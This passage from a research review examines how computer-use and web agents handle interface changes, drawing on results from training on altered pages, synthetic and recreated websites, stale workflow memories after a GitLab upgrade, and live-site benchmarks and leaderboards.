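| 6,500, small text and zoomed | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 6,500, all changes | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 25,000, all changes, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points |
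| 25,000, all changes, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 25,000, public datasets, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

Training on zoomed pages did not make the model better at handling zoom. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the training degraded the model, and that more data degraded it more. The averages support this only for the run with three passes. The untrained model scored only 63.0% in another measurement, so scores of 62.9% and 63.1% are no different from no training. Going from 6,500 examples to 25,000 lowered the score by 0.2 points, and repeating the 25,000 lowered it by another 1.5, which suggests that repetition was more of a problem than quantity.

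Some individual results are worse than the averages. After training on 25,000 altered examples, accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2% in one setting, and accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 fell by about 6 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned artifacts of the altered pages, such as odd styling, instead of learning to ignore changes in appearance. If so, training on unaltered pages should have worked better, but it did not. They also describe larger losses on the kinds of change the model had practiced, but the two one-pass runs in the table have nearly identical results.

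The adapter's small size is a more plausible explanation. Ishmam and Marino tried LoRA with ranks of 4, 8 and 16 in *TimeWarp*, and it did much worse than training all the weights. A model may be unable to learn a new way of locating elements through an adapter this small. Wang and colleagues tested no larger rank, so their result is only weak evidence about what fuller training on altered pages could do.

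The imitation loss may also be partly responsible. It treats a coordinate as text to copy, so a click slightly off the recorded point counts as an error even when it lands inside the button. Reinforcement learning can reward any click that hits the button. GTA1 used reinforcement learning with data from the same five public datasets and improved on UI-TARS's relational accuracy, so the datasets are unlikely to be the cause. This comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the adapter, because Wang and colleagues' run differed from GTA1's in both the loss and the amount of data, and possibly in how many weights could change.

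Qwen-3 4B's gains in *TimeWarp* show that imitation can work with varied interfaces. But that model imitated plans and reasoning and chose elements by number from a text outline, whereas UI-TARS had to produce coordinates from a screenshot. UI-TARS had also trained on millions of labeled elements already, which may have left it little to learn from another 25,000. The stronger model that filtered the altered examples may also have removed some of the most instructive ones.

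### Practice on thousands of websites

Other researchers use many different websites instead of redesigning one. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) collects 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate working websites, each from a short description and a screenshot that sets the visual style. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses a coding agent to rebuild real sites from screenshots, for about $3.60 each, and trains agents on 97 of them.

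| Training sites | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGym | Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,167 tasks, each on a different unseen site | 26.2% | 42.9% |
| INFINITEWEB | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| | | OSWorld | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| | | MobileWorld | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Recreated sites | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| | | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
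| | Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| | | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |

Every score rose, even though the tests used sites or apps outside the training sets. Since memorized positions would not help on unfamiliar interfaces, the agents must have learned something else in training that does. The smallest gains are less certain. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3-4B went from solving 13 of 165 tasks to solving 23, a gain of about 1.8 standard errors.

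The agents may have learned skills that have little to do with layout. Zhang and colleagues looked at desktop tasks that UI-TARS had failed on every run before training and passed on every run afterwards. When asked to install Spotify, the agent had originally searched for the program and declared the task done without clicking Install. After training, it clicked Install, entered the password and waited for the installation to finish. In other cases, the trained agent kept looking for an option after a first search failed, or avoided repeating the same few actions. These habits are useful on any interface, including one that never changes.

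In WebGym, Bai and colleagues taught their agent similar habits. They trained it to repeat its own successful attempts, leaving out any step that had not changed the screen, and had it keep notes as it worked. Lowering the limit on steps per attempt raised its best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, the largest single improvement among the training choices they compared.

### Is it the layouts or the tasks?

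Bai and colleagues came closest to testing variety directly. They removed half of the topic areas from the WebGym training set, which left 53% of the tasks, and the agent's best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. Roughly 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only about 36,000 attempts, so repetition of tasks does not explain the loss. But removing a topic also removes its websites, their layouts and their tasks. An agent that reads unfamiliar pages well may still do badly on hotel sites if it has never practiced booking a hotel, because it doesn't know how bookings work.

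The other two studies also added tasks and interfaces together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. UI-TARS scored 27.3% on OSWorld after training on 200 INFINITEWEB tasks, 29.7% after 400 and 31.4% after 600, but the new tasks came with new sites and designs. Chae and colleagues found that agents generally improved with more recreated sites, but each site also added about 50 tasks.

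Training on existing recordings sometimes worked as well as training on recreated sites. A collection of earlier web-agent datasets raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on Online-Mind2Web to 24.1%, almost the same as the 24.5% from recreated sites. Chae and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the collection and the test. But the same collection lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 13.2% to 11.4%.

None of these studies separates the effect of varied layouts from the effect of varied tasks, but INFINITEWEB has most of what such a test would need. It builds a site's data and functions separately from its visual design, so Zhang and colleagues could in principle give one shop ten designs and keep its products and tasks the same. One agent would train on all ten designs and another on a single design, with the same tasks and number of attempts. Both would then be tested on an eleventh design.

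Park and colleagues compared training on one phone user's content with training on eight users' content. They kept the amount of training equal, but they varied only what the apps contained and left the controls in the same places.

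## What happens after a real upgrade and on live websites

An agent can depend on an old layout even if its model never learned that layout in training. Many agents save notes, workflows or short programs from completed tasks and reuse them later, which can take much less time and far fewer tokens than working out every step again. EchoPath, a system by Zhao and colleagues that replays recorded clicks, cut the median token use for a repeated task by more than 90% and the median time by about 60%. But a saved workflow describes the site as it was when the workflow was recorded, so it becomes outdated when the site's owners change a page.

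### How a saved workflow goes stale

A workflow that runs as code has to find each element before it can click. It does this with a selector, a rule that picks out an element by its place in the page's tree, its styling class, its text or an identifier. El Hattami and colleagues compared how three releases of GitLab mark up the link that opens a project's commit history:

| GitLab version | Link in the page's code | What a selector can use |
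|---|---|---|
| 15.7 | Classes "nav-link" and "stat-link", text "48 Commits" | Class names, or text that changes with every commit |
| 16.11 | A button-style link with the text "History" | Class name or text |
| 18.9 | The text "History" and the test identifier "last-commit-history" | The test identifier |

Programmers add test identifiers so that automated tests can find an element regardless of its styling or position. A selector that uses the identifier in version 18.9 should keep working if a designer moves or recolors the button. A selector based on the "stat-link" class from version 15.7 would not find the new button.

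Software testers had this problem long before web agents existed. Their scripts click through a site after each change to its code, and a script breaks when a selector stops matching, even if the site still works. El Hattami and colleagues cite research from 2011 on repairing such scripts and from 2016 on generating sturdier selectors. Unlike a test script, an agent can read the new page and look for another route. But an agent that trusts an outdated note may click the wrong element, whereas a script would usually stop with an error that a programmer could see.

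### Old memories on a new GitLab

El Hattami and colleagues measured how much stale memories hurt agents on the 180 GitLab-only tasks in WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. Most of these tasks involve projects, repositories, groups or members, and others involve issues, files or merge requests (requests to add changes to a project). The researchers upgraded the site with GitLab's official procedure, which kept the projects and users but changed the interface. Version 16.0 introduced new navigation and a new default editor, and version 16.11 moved project information into a sidebar.

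The researchers tested three memory systems, all with the model GPT-5.3 Codex and a limit of 30 steps per task. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable workflows from past attempts, and ReasoningBank extracts general strategies. Both add the stored text to the model's prompt. SKILL.nb, their own system, stores workflows that mix written instructions with code.

The researchers tested each system on the newer versions both with its frozen memory from version 15.7 and with an empty memory. They restored the frozen memory before every task and discarded anything the agent learned during the task.

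| Memory system | 16.11, fresh | 16.11, frozen | Change | 18.9, fresh | 18.9, frozen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | −14.4 points | 48.9% | 34.4% | −14.4 points |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | −10.6 points | 50.0% | 38.9% | −11.1 points |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | −1.7 points | 61.1% | 61.7% | +0.6 points |

The changes come from the task counts, so they can differ by 0.1 from the rounded percentages.

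The fresh runs matter because the newer versions were easier. Starting from an empty memory, all three systems did better on them than on version 15.7. ReasoningBank solved about 45% of the GitLab tasks in the ordinary benchmark. Comparing only that score with the frozen run on version 18.9 would show a loss of about 6 points, instead of the 11 measured against the fresh run. El Hattami and colleagues suggest that newer versions have more reliable selectors, and that the model may know those versions better from its original training.

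In the logs, the researchers found frozen memories that still contained old click identifiers and procedures that depended on the page's geometry. These memories, stored as readable text, are direct evidence of reliance on a layout. However, the researchers do not count how many failures this reliance caused, and two other differences between the runs could account for part of the losses.

A fresh run starts with an empty memory but appears to add to it as it goes, as the study's other fresh runs do, so it can learn the new version while a frozen run cannot. An old memory could therefore do worse than a fresh one without being worse than no memory. Running the same model on the new versions with no memory would show whether the old memory hurts performance.

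Systems with memories can also get worse without an upgrade. In a separate test, the systems worked through all 812 WebArena-Verified tasks five times on unchanged sites, with reworded instructions and different starting pages. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 46.4% to 39.4% and ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 45.2%, although both kept updating their memories. SKILL.nb rose from 53.7% to 55.7%. To isolate the upgrade's effect, the researchers would need to reuse the frozen memories on version 15.7 too.

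Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses. If we treat the runs as independent, Agent Workflow Memory's losses are about 2.8 standard errors and ReasoningBank's are just over 2. The evidence is probably somewhat stronger than this, because the fresh and frozen runs used the same tasks. The comparison between systems is less certain. SKILL.nb's change was better than ReasoningBank's by 8.9 points on version 16.11 and 11.7 points on version 18.9, but each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points if we again treat the runs as independent. SKILL.nb's own changes have margins of about 10 points, so its old memory may have done some harm that the test was too small to detect.

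### Gates and fallbacks

SKILL.nb keeps three descriptions of a step: the code that carried it out, a written procedure, and a short statement of its intent. It also stores gates, which are small programs that check what the browser shows before and after the step. They can look at the web address, the visible text or the contents of a form, but not at the benchmark's scoring. A step then runs as follows:

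1. **Check the starting state.** If the page does not match what the step expects, the agent tries to repair the mismatch. If it cannot, the step fails.
2. **Run the code,** if the step has any that passed earlier validation.
3. **Check the result.** If the gate passes, the agent goes on to the next step.
4. **Fall back.** If the gate fails, the agent follows the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the intent alone.

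When a quarter or more of a workflow's steps have failed or needed repair, the agent makes a new plan for the rest of the task.

In the workflow for creating a merge request, for instance, one gate requires the URL to contain "/-/merge_requests/new" and the page to show the right heading and the controls for choosing branches. In one recorded failure, the browser was still on the project's main page, and the gate detected this before the agent tried to fill in the missing form.

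The commit-history link shows why falling back could help after an upgrade. Code written for version 15.7 may find no element with the old class, and a procedure that relies on clicking the number of commits may also fail. But "open the commit history" still describes the task after the link becomes a History button. In terms of the Submit button example, the agent first looks for a stored identifier and eventually looks for the button by its meaning.

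El Hattami and colleagues tested SKILL.nb on 258 hard tasks, with and without some of its parts. The full system solved 38.4%, compared with 31.0% when it could not fall back from code and 32.6% without gates. Both differences are less than two standard errors. The gates had a clearer effect on memory updates. When updates were checked against tasks that had worked before, 18.6% of the checks failed without gates, compared with 3.3% with them. All of these tests used unchanged sites. Fallbacks plausibly protected SKILL.nb during the GitLab upgrade, but testing this would require switching them off on version 18.9.

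A gate can also be wrong. One that checks only whether the agent pressed Save would have passed the program in Li's *PreAct* that saved no contact. A gate can also depend on the old interface, so if a redesign changes a heading the gate checks for, the agent may abandon code that still works.

EchoPath similarly distinguishes a target that has moved from a procedure that no longer applies. If image matching cannot find a button but the rest of the screen matches the recording, a model looks for that one button. If the wrong application is open or a required document is missing, the system drops the recording and plans again. Its main experiment changed only the screen resolution, so it does not show how often this approach would recover a workflow after a redesign.

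### When a benchmark depends on the live web

The GitLab researchers knew exactly when the site changed and could go back to the old version, but live websites change without notice, and some supposedly fixed benchmarks use them. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI describes a task to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor's live site. The checker looks for elements at absolute XPaths, which are exact routes through the page's tree from the top. If TripAdvisor changed the structure of the page, an agent could find the right hotel and still fail because the checker relies on the old layout.

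By Epoch AI's count, roughly 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks depend on live data. If website changes broke nine of them, an unchanged agent's score would drop by up to 2.5 percentage points.

The benchmark's maintainers also change the tasks. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced a major revision that affected most instructions and scoring programs. Epoch AI found that about another 10% of instructions had changed since then. Corrections make a benchmark fairer, but they can also raise scores even if the agents haven't improved.

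A high OSWorld score may also be weak evidence of how well an agent handles layouts, because agents can avoid much of the interface. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages to fill in a table instead of using the spreadsheet program, so moving that program's toolbar would not have affected it. Scripting is a legitimate way to do the tasks, but it means that an agent that is bad at finding moved buttons could still score well on a changed desktop.

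### Comparing frozen and live scores

Agents' published scores are not always lower on live sites than on frozen copies. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which uses self-hosted sites, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live ones.

This 25-point difference does not mean that live websites are easier for the model, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, inputs and scoring. The model used both page code and screenshots on WebArena-Verified but only screenshots on Online-Mind2Web. Outsiders cannot inspect an airline's database, so live benchmarks often rely on a person or another model to judge the attempt. A lenient judge would raise the live score, and a strict or faulty scoring program would lower the score on the frozen benchmark.

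Changes in score are more informative when the same agents run the same tests before and after training. Chae and colleagues trained two agents on recreated websites. Both improved more on the live Online-Mind2Web than on the self-hosted WebArena-Lite, so what they learned on copies also helped on live sites.

Strong agents can also do well on tasks that include live sites. Browser Use, a company that makes browser-agent software, reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the 100 tasks in its test, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The tasks include multi-step navigation, forms, PDFs and combining information from several live websites. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's score is about 71% to 87%. The agent can work on many current sites, but the test didn't measure how its score would change if those sites were redesigned.

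### Why a live failure is hard to explain

An agent might book a hotel room on a frozen copy of a website, then fail on the real site a week later. The site may have moved the calendar, added a cookie banner or sold the last room. It may also have loaded slowly or misclassified the agent as an attacker. Rerunning the agent does not isolate the cause, because the site may have changed again and the researcher cannot restore the old version.

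Blocking alone can produce a large gap. Let s be the agent's success rate on tasks it can reach and b the share of tasks where the site blocks it. If the two are unrelated,

live success = (1 − b) × s.

If b is 38%, as *WebHarbor* reported for Online-Mind2Web, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score 0.62 × 80%, or about 50%. Its score would drop by about 30 points even if it handled every layout perfectly.

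GPT-5.4 could not have scored 92.8% if sites had blocked 38% of the tasks counted in its score. The share of tasks blocked must therefore depend on how the agent connects, when it runs or which tasks the researchers count. Two scores for the same model on live websites may differ for any of these reasons.

If researchers saved the page on which an agent failed, they could move the calendar back to its old position, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent now clicks correctly. But a saved page can test only a single click, not the whole booking. Upgrading self-hosted software such as GitLab allows a test of the complete task, though an upgrade changes many things at once.

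### Where the strongest agents stand

The best scores on OSWorld-Verified are now well above the original human result of about 72%. The table uses Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, and includes three older models from the perturbation tests. Each agent had at most 100 steps.

| Agent | Success on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
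| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 10.3% |

The top agent can write and run code, while the five models below it worked without code or an accessibility tree. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 differ by about nine tasks, with one run each, so the difference could easily be chance. Nine broken live tasks would lower a score by about the same amount.

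Much of the evidence on fonts, themes and zoom comes from the older models, and an agent that solves 86% of the tasks may use the screen quite differently from one that solves 27%. The newest models in the tests of disturbed web pages were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared only in a test with pictures of store shelves. None of the perturbation experiments described so far included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

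OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use as an improvement in its new models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better vision, which could help an agent with small or crowded targets. General claims like these do not measure how much performance a model loses after a redesign.

Agents still leave many tasks unfinished on *OSWorld 2.0*. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints. Full completion requires reaching every checkpoint, while a partial score gives credit for those the agent reached.

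OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. The software company Powerdrill says this is a partial score on the tasks that work offline. Steel, whose leaderboard collects results from several sources, lists partial scores above 75% but a best full-completion rate of 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists a higher full-completion rate of 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Steel notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for its run, which may explain why the two lists disagree.

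When Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was last revised in September, the official ranking had not changed since June 25, so it was also too out of date to settle the matter. Different releases of the benchmark contain different tasks and scoring rules, so small differences between the published results mean little.

The choice of score would also affect the results of a test of interface changes. If a moved button makes an agent miss one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score for that task falls by less than 4 points, but it no longer completes the task. If researchers reported only partial scores, they could greatly understate the redesign's effect on a user who needs the whole task done.

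### Would a perturbation test predict live success?

A perturbation test is most useful if agents whose scores drop only slightly on altered copies of a site also do well on live sites. None of the studies discussed so far measures this relationship. A study could test many agents on a frozen site, on altered copies of it and on live sites, then check whether the drops on the altered copies predict the live scores.

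A simple correlation would be misleading, because a strong agent may be both less sensitive to changes and better at live tasks for unrelated reasons. The study should therefore ask whether sensitivity predicts live success among agents with similar scores on the frozen site. A partial correlation does this:

r = (r_DL − r_DF × r_LF) / √((1 − r_DF²)(1 − r_LF²)),

where D is the drop after an interface change, L is live success and F is success on the original frozen site. Each r on the right is the ordinary correlation between the two measures in its subscript.

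Suppose agents with larger drops under perturbation do worse on live sites (r_DL = −0.6) and on the frozen site (r_DF = −0.7), while frozen and live success rise together (r_LF = 0.8). The partial correlation between drop and live success, controlling for frozen success, is then only about −0.09. The perturbation test would add almost nothing to what the frozen score already predicted, even though its simple correlation with live success looks strong.

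Such a study would need more agents than most perturbation tests have used. With eight agents, as in *StressWeb*, a partial correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each agent would also need to be run enough times to keep noise in its measured drop from hiding a real relationship.

A study that changed only colors and button positions could also find no link between its results and success on live websites, because it left out the changes in procedure that agents often face after a real update.
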